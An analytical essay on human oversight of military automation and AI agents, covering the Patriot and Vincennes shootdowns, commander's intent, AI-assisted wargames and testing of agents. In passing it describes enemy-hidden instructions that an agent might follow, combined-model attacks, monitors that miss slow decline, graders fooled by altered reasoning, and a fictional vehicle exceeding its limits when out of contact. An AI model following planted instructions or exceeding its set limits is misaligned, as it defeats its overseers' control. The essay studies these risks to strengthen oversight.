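The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war were there mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley (2007) counts eleven engagements by US batteries, including the two shootdowns.

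Late on 22 March, a British Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification request, received no friendly reply, and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found a chain of contributory factors:

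- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
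- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

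In the other case, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that military investigators traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked for the study that Hawley describes. Hawley accepts that the operators showed automation bias but puts most of the responsibility on the system's development and the crews' training. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. Over two decades, upgrades had turned the crews from operators into supervisors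 of an automatic system, but the Army still drilled them in routines. The Army's board of inquiry called the system too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley's view seems right, at least for the Tornado. The missing reply was consistent with the software's label, and the crew had little else to go on. The Pentagon's news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew fired according to existing procedures. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation orders its people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the order and not with the operator's psychology. A more sceptical crew would have had to disobey their training within a minute, while believing that a missile was heading for them.

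The order to trust Patriot also had some basis. Nine of the eleven engagements, or 82 per cent, were against real missiles, and the Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic system would be needed under heavy missile attack. But all nine were ballistic missiles, and the one target labelled an anti-radiation missile was a British Tornado jet. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why crews need to know how reliable each kind of label is, since a good overall record may come entirely from the easier kind. The board recommended giving operators more control. That would probably have saved the Tornado, but in a real barrage a crew that stops to question each label could respond too late.

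### Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The Airbus left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighter jets. The Vincennes shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff.

The cruiser had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea, and its sensors tracked the airliner correctly. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the Navy's historical office, explains how the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. An operator picked up a military transponder reply, most likely from an F-14 parked at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the airliner, which had just taken off. This was an easy mistake to make because the operator had to move the area being interrogated by hand to follow the selected aircraft. A sailor checked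 the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone.

Then the airliner's track number changed. The Vincennes had numbered it 4474, while a nearby frigate, the Sides, had numbered it 4131. Aegis matched both tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards a carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner, now numbered 4131, was climbing at about 360 knots and sending only a civilian code. Rogers fired when the airliner was about ten miles away.

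The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could not explain the reports of a descent. In his endorsement of the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the misread altitude by far the most puzzling mistake. Four members of the watch believed the aircraft was descending, and it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire. The reused number that Cox describes would explain how a competent crew could read a correct display and wrongly conclude that the aircraft was descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported at the time that the crew had also misread the aircraft's speed, bearing and transponder signals.

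Kahn and colleagues use Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry does not support this account. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The crew therefore had no recommendation to reject. They had correct data on altitude and transponder code, but because they already expected an attack, they set the data aside or never looked at it under the right track number.

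The clearest case of too much trust that morning occurred on the frigate Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, saw a contact that was climbing gradually, emitted no fighter radar signals and did not react when the Sides aimed its missile radar at it. He correctly concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis system, had a better picture, so he did not pass on his assessment.

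Crowe argued that the errors probably did not change the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft that approached from a military airfield during a battle and ignored radio warnings would have looked hostile anyway. Other captains who were there disagreed and blamed Rogers's aggressiveness. Crowe's judgment deserves some caution, since he also told the press that the Vincennes had been in international waters and later admitted this was wrong. He gave better practical advice when he suggested that the large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that nobody would have to work it out from a string of numbers.

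### How long did officers look at Lavender's output?

The debate over human review intensified greatly with Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early news reports said officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues write that this was likely incorrect, citing a later Washington Post report. They say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

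They make this correction in a footnote and give no review times of their own, so the question is still open. The two accounts are also compatible. Suppose commanders accept any name with at least a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the scores are accurate. A list of 1,000 names, each at exactly that threshold, would then contain about 100 people marked by mistake. Officers who only confirm that the score is above the threshold will not find those 100, whether they spend twenty seconds or twenty minutes on each name. To find them, they would need information that the software lacked.

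Where the threshold explanation is right, much of the responsibility moves from the reviewing officer to whoever chose the threshold. "Automation bias" is then a poor name for the problem, as it was in the Tornado case, because the officers were following their commanders' decision.

### When approval becomes routine

Human review can become a formality without anyone ordering it. Richard and colleagues describe an invented system that continually reassigns units as their condition changes and asks an officer to approve each change. The number of requests each officer gets depends on the software's output, not on the size of the staff. Requests multiply in heavy fighting, so the officer has the least time for each when mistakes matter most. If the officer approves almost everything, the software is in effect making the decisions, although the officer still formally makes them.

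The approval rate can't reveal whether this has happened, because it rises both when the software improves and when officers stop checking. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations and approve 960 of them:

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations received | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 | 5 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 | 35 |
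| Wrong recommendations approved | 10 | 95 |

Both approve 96 per cent of the advice they receive, but B acts on more than nine times as many mistakes. Its officers reject wrong advice hardly more often than right advice (5 per cent of the time against about 4). They accept too much wrong advice (automation bias) and reject too much right advice (algorithm aversion), so a general instruction to trust the software more, or less, would not help them. US officials said that officers reviewed every target in the 2026 war with Iran, but that assurance, like an approval rate, does not show what the reviewers caught.

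Richard and colleagues therefore recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why, because the same rejection can have very different causes. "A patrol reports that the bridge is down" indicates missing data that an engineer can add. "I don't trust this thing after Tuesday" may mean that one memorable failure has put an officer off a tool that is usually right. If officers stop citing anything from outside the software, they have probably stopped checking its advice against other sources.

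A log of rejections still leaves out the 95 wrong recommendations that B approved. To find such errors, staff have to check a sample of approvals and establish what was true, which is often difficult in war and takes them away from other work. With both records, a headquarters could estimate how often its officers follow right and wrong advice, and see whether their review improves decisions.

Keeping a record can also distort the behavior it measures. Hay points out that a commander who overrules the software and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed it can claim to have used the best tool available. If officers must explain every rejection in writing but can approve with a single click, approving becomes easier as well as safer for their careers. Asking for a reason on a random share of approvals too would reduce the pressure to approve.

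## Passing intent to machines, subordinate staffs and allies

After approving a plan, a commander has to explain it to the people and machines that will carry it out. Officers can give each other short orders because they share years of training. Software may fill the gaps in a short order differently than an officer would, and if it also passes the order to other headquarters, they may act on the software's interpretation without knowing that the order could be read another way.

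### What a short order leaves out

The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* says that commanders find it hard to put their intent into words, so even people sometimes have to work from a vague version of it.

Suppose a battalion is ordered to "delay the enemy at the river while preserving the force". An experienced commander knows that a delay means giving up ground slowly to gain time, and would ask what the time is for. If a company from a neighbouring battalion were still on the far bank, the commander would know to leave a bridge intact for it without being told.

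Planning software might compare three plans by how long they hold up the enemy and how many of the battalion's vehicles they cost:

| Plan | Enemy delayed until | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blow up both bridges now | 20:00 | 1 |
| Fight at the river | 18:00 | 9 |
| Withdraw early | 16:00 | 3 |

Blowing up the bridges looks best on both counts, but it strands the neighbouring company on the enemy's side. If the software interprets "the force" as the battalion, it has no basis for rejecting this plan.

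Once somebody rules that plan out, the choice depends on how many vehicles an hour of delay is worth. Fighting at the river gains two hours over the early withdrawal but loses six more vehicles, so software will choose to fight only if it values an hour at more than three vehicles. The order doesn't give a value, and a fixed one would mislead anyway. If the brigade needs until 18:00 to finish its defences behind the river, holding the enemy until 16:00 may achieve very little, and so may an extra hour after 18:00.

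The commander could fill the gaps like this:

| Gap in the order | What the commander could add |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Give the brigade time to finish its defences, probably until 18:00 |
| Priority | Until then, time matters more than vehicles, up to the loss limit |
| Limits | Keep the south bridge standing until the neighbouring company is across; an officer must approve any demolition |
| When to report | Four vehicles lost, or any enemy vehicle across the river |
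| When to stop | The defences are ready, or ten vehicles are lost |
| If the link fails | Stay on the near bank and follow the officer at the bridge |

Stating the purpose probably helps most. If the brigade finishes its defences at 17:00, software told only to hold until 18:00 will fight for another hour and lose vehicles needlessly. Software that was also given the purpose can stop, provided someone tells it that the defences are ready. The additions still don't cover every situation, such as a column of refugees reaching the bridge after the company has crossed.

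Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues write in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that training, team cohesion, common culture and trust shape how people use their initiative. When the subordinate is a machine, designers have to replace these with constraints and preferences, which can make it behave oddly. In one of their examples, a supply vehicle assigned to an infantry platoon keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it has grown attached to the sergeant, but it does this because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data.

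A language model has probably processed more doctrine than any officer has read, so it may fill most gaps in an order sensibly. That makes it harder to predict which gaps it will fill badly. Having the model repeat the order is little evidence that it interprets the words as the commander does. The commander would learn more by asking what it would do if a company were an hour late.

### Structured orders and free text

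Writing orders in a language with fixed fields can reduce misreadings. Diallo, Farmer and colleagues describe the Coalition Battle Management Language as an unambiguous way to exchange plans, orders and reports between command systems, simulations and robots. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved work on it in March 2006. Its intended successor, C2SIM, also covers a simulation's initial setup, which used to need a separate language.

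These languages have separate fields for who, what, where, when and why. The river order would list the battalion, a delay, the stretch between the two bridges, a start and end time, and, as the reason, the brigade's unfinished defences. Separate fields provide two guarantees that free text does not: a program can reject an order that has no end time, and systems from different countries can all read the same field in the same way.

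The phrase "while preserving the force" is hard to enter in a data field. Researchers have worked on formal grammars that can express intent as well as tasks, but somebody still has to decide what the phrase means. If the format has no place for acceptable losses, a busy staff will probably drop the phrase or put it in a comment that programs ignore. A correctly completed order may also lack detail that the receiving machine needs. A capable AI agent may be able to work out how to conduct a delay, but a simpler robot needs separate instructions for every movement.

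Language models let an officer write an order in ordinary language and send it in a structured format. Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* describes agents that use a language model to translate ordinary-language requests into a format that machines can process. Soldiers in Ukraine have typed questions into a Palantir mobile app that uses such a model. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a similar translator for fleets of uncrewed vessels.

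The commander's meaning can change when the model translates it into a structured order. Suppose the model turns "preserving the force" into "withdraw at 10 per cent losses" because the field requires a number. The battalion would withdraw after losing three of its 30 vehicles, when the commander would have accepted losing nine. It would leave the river too early even though every program carried out the order correctly. The officer could catch the error if the software displayed the structured order before sending it and highlighted each value it had supplied itself. However, an officer who sends dozens of orders in a watch will be tempted to approve them without checking.

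### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose treating machines more like subordinates under mission command, where commanders state the aim and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide on the spot how to achieve the aim within the commander's intent. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has adopted it as its overall command philosophy, although Western militaries practise it quite differently.

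People debating autonomous weapons usually demand meaningful human control, which Hepworth and colleagues define broadly as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. The operator needs enough information and time to intervene meaningfully. An enemy can prevent intervention by jamming the link, and constant supervision removes much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Under what Hepworth and colleagues call meaningful human command, the commander would set the purpose and limits and remain accountable, while the machine chose how to act. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a somewhat different idea, modelled on the directives that patients write in advance about their medical care.

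Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional evacuation in which an uncrewed vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden under trees. The order puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit, and must send a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. It then briefs the mission, route and limits back to the commander.

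The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to consult the commander, detects that its message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches surgery.

The slower speed and the detour together add nearly 10 per cent, about twice the limit, but the order's wording would let software apply the 5 per cent rule to each change of route separately. Ten detours of 4 per cent would then add 40 per cent without triggering a message. The order also doesn't cover lost contact. Driving on was probably right for a badly wounded soldier, but the same rule would let an armed vehicle exceed its limits whenever an enemy jammed it.

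In 2020 Robert Bunker judged that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative applied only partly to machines. Hepworth and colleagues use their story to argue that all four apply, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. But their story is no evidence that a real vehicle would behave as well as the one they wrote about. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust doesn't apply, because the machine can't trust the commander. They also point out that researchers measure shared understanding only on the human side and haven't defined it for machines.

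In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) makes a similar proposal based on a hobby project. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, runs dozens of AI agents that search for underpriced AI hardware. They act within the intent Nichols has stated, even when Nichols is out of reach. Nichols admits that the project is weak evidence about battle, since a failure costs only some money.

Nichols is more persuasive about responsibility. Agents can pass tasks to one another, but an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, so whoever fielded it has to answer for everything it passes on. Agents can also fail together because a thousand of them may run on the same model, whereas one soldier's poor performance seldom affects a thousand others.

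### Who decides when everyone sees the same map

A shared, machine-generated operating picture could give subordinates more freedom. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) argue that mission command works best when detailed data flow up and short, relevant guidance flows down, because extra information improves decisions only up to a point. They imagine a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut who sees an alert about an armoured column and requests a strike, while analysts at headquarters study the wider battle.

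The captain benefits from not having to wait for headquarters to explain the situation. But software chose the alert, so the captain can act only on the information it let through. If it left out a friendly patrol in the same ravine, the captain's greater freedom to act would do harm.

The same data go to senior leaders who can overrule the captain, and Matei and Reed accept that this can tempt those leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. A general might see on the display that a platoon has stopped at a bridge and order it forward, unaware that it stopped because a soldier noticed wires underneath and has not yet reported them.

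Until now, commanders' limited time has protected subordinates from much of this. A general who spent two minutes on each of 100 platoons would need more than three hours, so most platoons would be left alone. Software could send instructions to all 100 at once. US cadets in a study by Lushenko and Sparrow were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where a machine gave the directions, so at least some future officers would dislike the change.

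Both claims are plausible because the technology allows both uses, and Matei and Reed don't measure how often senior commanders intervene once they have such a picture. A headquarters could measure this fairly easily by counting the orders that skip a level of command before and after it adopts the software.

### When software connects the staffs

Subordinate staffs also have to understand each other, and AI agents could replace conversations between people. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with more of their invented scenarios.

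One system links several levels of command and reorders priorities as the situation changes. In the river case, it might take an artillery battery away from the battalion because it received intelligence about a bigger attack elsewhere, or because it misinterpreted the intent and put saving the guns ahead of the delay. The new order would look the same either way. Lower headquarters then reassign their own units to fit, so a mistake could spread before anyone questions it. Attaching the changed assumption to each new order would help, as long as the software records it at the time.

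The same system can also give staffs different plans from the same inputs, even when no one makes an error, because small variations build up over many planning steps. One plan may take longer to produce than the other. The variety can be useful if the staffs compare their plans, but it is dangerous if each assumes that the other has the same one. For example, two battalions might both move to the north bridge, each expecting the other to hold the south bridge.

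Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that shared models reduce the diversity of thought that lets people recognise what the models miss. Both problems can occur together. The two battalions might produce plans that differ in every position and timing, yet neither battalion might consider that the enemy could cross by boat.

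Sub-plans can conflict even when each is sound. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, separate agents handle supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, and a coordinating agent combines the results. In the river example, the supply agent might send fuel trucks over the south bridge at 15:00, while the strike agent plans to destroy that bridge at 14:30. The supply officer and the artillery officer would probably have discovered the conflict when they talked. Once the coordinating agent replaces their discussion, the headquarters loses a check that it may never have documented.

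Software could do part of this checking better than people because it can easily compare times and places across plans. It needs those details in a consistent form, which is an argument for structured orders between agents even if officers write in free text. In several of the scenarios, however, agents send each other summaries in ordinary language. Both agents above could accept "The bridge will be available this afternoon" because it gives no exact time. Richard and colleagues also warn that an error can seem more authoritative each time an agent relays it.

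Coalitions add the problem of who is allowed to decide. Each nation has its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority, and in the coalition scenario each nation's system feeds a common one that combines the results. The technical work of connecting a new ally also changes who communicates with whom, without any national authority having agreed to that change. Responsibility becomes harder to trace even as the allies' operating pictures become more consistent.

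Suppose one country lets its aircraft fire on an unidentified boat that approaches a warship, while another requires proof that the boat is hostile. If the common system's summary lists both countries' aircraft as "available to engage", it omits this difference. The second country's pilots might refuse the task at the last moment, or carry it out without their government's authority. Each aircraft's entry would need to include its national limits, and the summary would have to keep them.

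Technical compatibility is further along. Matei and Reed report that Ukraine's Delta worked with 15 command systems from 10 countries in a NATO interoperability exercise in July 2024. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven system had reached full operational capability, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Neither achievement determines which country's officer can stop a strike that several countries' software helped plan.

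### When the links fail

When jamming cuts the link between two headquarters, their operating pictures can diverge. Suppose a division and one of its brigades both show the same 40 rockets in reserve when the link fails. Each then commits 30 to a target. Together they have promised 60 rockets, so some unit will wait for support that doesn't exist. Neither headquarters can see the error on its display, because it hasn't received the other's decision.

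The simplest protection is to agree beforehand who controls the reserve when the link is down. Giving it all to the brigade avoids promising any of it twice but leaves the division with nothing. Splitting it evenly leaves each with 20, so neither can fire the 30 it wants. A display that shows when the two headquarters last exchanged data would at least warn both staffs that their figures may disagree.

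Reconnecting also creates errors. Suppose the division recorded at 10:30 that a bridge was down, using drone video from 10:25, and the brigade recorded at 10:40 that it was intact, using a patrol report from 09:50. Software that keeps the latest entry will wrongly list the bridge as intact. It should compare the times of the observations instead, and show both versions to a person if that doesn't settle it.

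A unit that loses its connection also loses any AI model that runs elsewhere. Nichols argues that reliance on distant servers centralises authority, because a unit that needs remote software to make decisions can't really act alone. A contract dispute can also cut off access to the model without any enemy action, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed. Nichols would give units smaller models that run on their own hardware, accepting some loss of performance.

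A local agent still works from the last intent it received. If the brigade finishes its defences at 17:00 and can't tell the battalion, even software given the purpose of the delay will keep fighting. Intent usually lasts longer than detailed instructions, which is why mission command suits broken communications. But mission command fails when the purpose changes, for example if the brigade decides to attack across the bridges it had wanted destroyed. An order to a machine therefore needs an expiry time and a safe action to take if no update arrives by then.

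### What wargames show about AI-assisted staffs

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The exercises mainly show how a group behaves when it has a language model to use, whereas the DASH trials timed and graded tools. Participants used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre-level Army staff played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged the AI-assisted team from using its AI tool, Donovan, at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write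 that the first plan anchored the team's thinking, delayed the corrections and nearly made it lose the game.

On 1 July, trainee strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But the facilitator noticed that they never addressed Taiwan, and Donovan didn't prompt them to. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by design, cannot do abductive reasoning, which they describe as making inferences about problems that have no precedent.

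The exercise doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The students, who are capable of such reasoning, also missed Taiwan. Taiwan comes up often in discussions of conflict between the United States and China, so the omission looks more like a poor search for relevant topics than a failure to imagine something new. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of late 2026.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and nobody can tell how much Donovan helped or hurt without a measured comparison with unassisted teams. A colonel's confident first suggestion can also anchor a staff. The Pacific game is still a useful warning, because one player deferred to the software even after the team had found the flaw. Wilcox and Metcalf advise staff to think about a problem before consulting the software, which takes little effort and might have helped.

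Other organisations have begun more systematic trials. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment held on 28 November 2025 that brought AI into all aspects of a wargame at once. Testing the uses together shows how they interact, but makes it harder to tell which one caused a given result. Yilmaz, Meyer zu Drewer and Moore connected a military simulation to a language-model assistant that analyses courses of action, to study the assistant's technical and human effects together.

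### Will war outrun human command?

Some writers expect battle to become too fast for any of these arrangements. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* raises the possibility that the battlefield will become untenable for human cognition. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects AI to control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, once it can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. He argues that any military that keeps people in or on the loop would then lose, because its enemy would exploit every pause.

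Lacey would leave the decision to start a war to people, though defences would respond to an attack without waiting for them. People would also write the commander's intent, which Lacey thinks would probably run to tens of thousands of pages and be the last order they gave. Agents would carry it out across thousands of drone swarms, and some would travel with the swarms in case communications failed.

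The argument is strongest for cyberattacks and missile defence, where people may have seconds or less to react. Much of war is slower, because drones and ships have to travel. The Taiwan Strait, one of Lacey's examples, is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would need more than 50 minutes to cross it. Nobody could steer thousands of drones individually in that time, but a commander could call off the attack or change its targets.

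The order's enormous length is a weakness in the plan. At two minutes a page, one officer would need 1,000 hours to read 30,000 pages. The order would also contain about 450 million pairs of pages that might contradict each other. Software could search for the contradictions, but people would depend on it to understand their own order. Intent is supposed to be short so that it still helps when events depart from the plan. An order of that length is closer to an attempt to foresee everything. Lacey adds that the machines would ignore moral limits unless somebody had included them in the order.

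Wilcox and Metcalf, whose article came out before Lacey's, take the opposite view. They argue that AI may help with control but can't take over command, because commanders who don't understand the process can't keep violence tied to a political purpose. A country that fully agreed might still remove people from the loop because it expected its enemy to do so, which is the competitive pressure Lacey describes. But their argument implies that the faster side could win battles and still fail to achieve its political purpose if its software had misinterpreted that purpose.

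Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that relying on AI gradually erodes it. Lacey wants officers to understand war more deeply than any earlier generation, because they would have to put everything into the order before the fighting began. If machines do most of the planning and fighting, officers will have to get that understanding from exercises, probably with the software switched off.

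Nichols would start much smaller, with units of ten people and many agents working on real missions for a year. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of lethal force. People would then have time to learn how agents misread orders while the mistakes were still tolerable. Lacey would probably consider a year too slow, but also accepts that the machines may prove brittle and fail when they meet something outside their training data. People who still understood the battle would then have to take over.

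## Testing, training and rules for human oversight

When the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Tests show how the version tested behaved at the time, but a commander needs to know how the software will behave months later, in another place, with an enemy interfering.

### Claim, evidence and argument

Engineers set out their reasoning in an assurance case, which contains a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from tests or use, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For an agent that watches a strait, the claim might be that it will report at least 95 per cent of ships over 50 metres long. The evidence might be a spring trial in which it reported 194 out of 200. The argument would be that the radars, traffic and software will be much the same in service as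 in the trial.

A claim about a system can be false even when the evidence for it is accurate. For example, a trial held entirely in calm seas shows little about how the system will perform in a winter storm. Richard and colleagues think the argument linking evidence to claim is the weak part of the case for AI agents, because a programme can complete every required test without giving anyone good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. They also separate testing from the decision to field a system, which depends on need, cost and schedule as well and usually belongs to someone outside the test organisation.

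### What testers take for granted

Richard and colleagues examined what established tests assume about the system under test. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the source explained what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They identified eight assumptions in four groups and conclude that agents weaken all eight.

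Three of the assumptions are about specifying in advance what the system can do, what information it will receive, and what it will connect to. Nobody can test every case, so testers sort cases into classes and try a few from each. For an agent that reassigns units, moving a repair company between two rear areas and removing a company an hour before the attack it is meant to screen both count as reassigning one unit. A tester who tries only the first case doesn't learn how the agent handles the second. Agents also find their own sources, so one may read a document in which an enemy has hidden instructions, and a language model may follow them. Checking the document's format would not catch the instructions.

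Testers make three other assumptions, all about stability: that repeated runs are comparable, that results stay valid until someone declares a change, and that the goal stays fixed. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a serious failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails seriously in less than about 1 in 100 runs. But the runs are not independent if the agent remembers earlier ones. It may succeed in run 300 because of something it stored in run 12, and do worse on a new mission with an empty memory. Months of stored notes can also change its behaviour without changing its version number, so nothing prompts a retest.

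Testers also assume that tests of a system's parts show how the whole will behave. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output from two language models less than 3 per cent of the time when attacking each alone, but 43 per cent when using them together. A headquarters would not combine models in that way, so the figures don't carry over, but they show that two safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. Testing the whole system is also difficult. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

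The remaining assumption is that a person can supervise the system. To do so, they need an accurate idea of what it is doing, the authority to stop it and enough time. If an agent's new order to a drone takes effect in 30 seconds and the officer needs 40 to understand it, the officer can't prevent a mistake, however alert they are. Richard and colleagues don't assess how to restore this assumption, because that would require experiments on people and a measured baseline for the system's behaviour. They call it the largest gap. Until someone fills it, a promise that an officer will oversee the system doesn't show that the officer can catch its mistakes.

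The review rests on fairly thin evidence. The researchers interviewed only a dozen people, for 30 to 60 minutes each, and found them through personal contacts. They ran no experiments but inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, and many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints and have not been tried in a military setting. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers rely on skills that nobody writes down. The researchers' basic reasoning still seems right, since an agent with six months of new memory is not quite the system that testers examined. Nobody knows how much difference this makes, and some agents might perform as well after a year as on the first day.

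### Claims that testers could support

Testers can still support narrower claims. "The agent keeps an accurate picture of the strait" is too broad, but they might claim that, with a specified set of six radars, the agent reports at least 95 per cent of ships over 50 metres, and that the result varies by no more than three percentage points between runs. The claim could also state that the agent cannot label a ship hostile without an officer's approval, and that the evidence expires after 60 days or as soon as anyone connects a seventh radar.

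Richard and colleagues propose ten kinds of narrower claim:

- **Specified behaviour.** The agent has a limited role. Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks right. Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent carries them out.
- **Stability.** Testers can tell a real change from normal variation and trace its cause. Corrections reach every decision that depends on the wrong information, in time to matter.
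- **Several agents together.** Testers measure the whole group, observe the messages between its members, trace failures to their origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group.

A correct answer can hide a failure in how an agent reached it. An agent that has to check whether the northern road is clear might look at the southern road by mistake and answer correctly because both are clear. To catch this, testers need a record of every step. Reading thousands of these records takes many people, so some testers have another language model grade them, which is risky. In the first benchmark of such graders with expert labels, none did well on all types of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider these graders better suited to exploration and triage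 than to certification.

Fixed rules are more dependable, but they work only for things a program can check. For example, a program can block any order that lacks an officer's approval, but it can't reliably block every order that might start a war, which is often what the commander cares about most.

### Limits on place and task

Commanders can take some precautions without waiting for better tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that they set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, and prepare to change its settings as conditions change. The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado supports this advice, because the battery's software used criteria covering missile types from around the world.

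CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can use a convoy's speed and its distance from a bridge to calculate when it will arrive. No comparable formula predicts whether the enemy will defend the bridge, and there is little data because wars are rare and armies hide what they do. A commander could reasonably let staff rely on the software for arrival times but treat its forecast of the enemy's next move as one of several assessments.

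Developers of self-driving cars already declare limits of this kind, specifying the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the car, and test it within them. Commanders will find this harder because an enemy who learns the limits can try to push the battle outside them. The closest military example is probably Army Cyber Command's short trial of tightly limited agents.

### Monitoring and retesting

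Organisations that monitor AI in service mostly watch the data going in and have less experience watching what an agent does. In research outside the military, monitors that adapt to an agent's recent behaviour detected several kinds of anomaly faster than fixed thresholds did. But adaptive monitors can also miss a slow decline in performance. If a monitor compares each week with the previous one and sounds an alarm at a drop of five percentage points, an agent that loses two points a week will fall 20 points in ten weeks without triggering the alarm.

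One proposal for detecting changes in an agent after testing is to keep a frozen copy of the version testers approved, periodically give it and the agent in service the same reports, and compare their answers. If the answers differ, someone still has to find out where the ships were to determine which version is right, because the agent in service may have learned something useful about local traffic.

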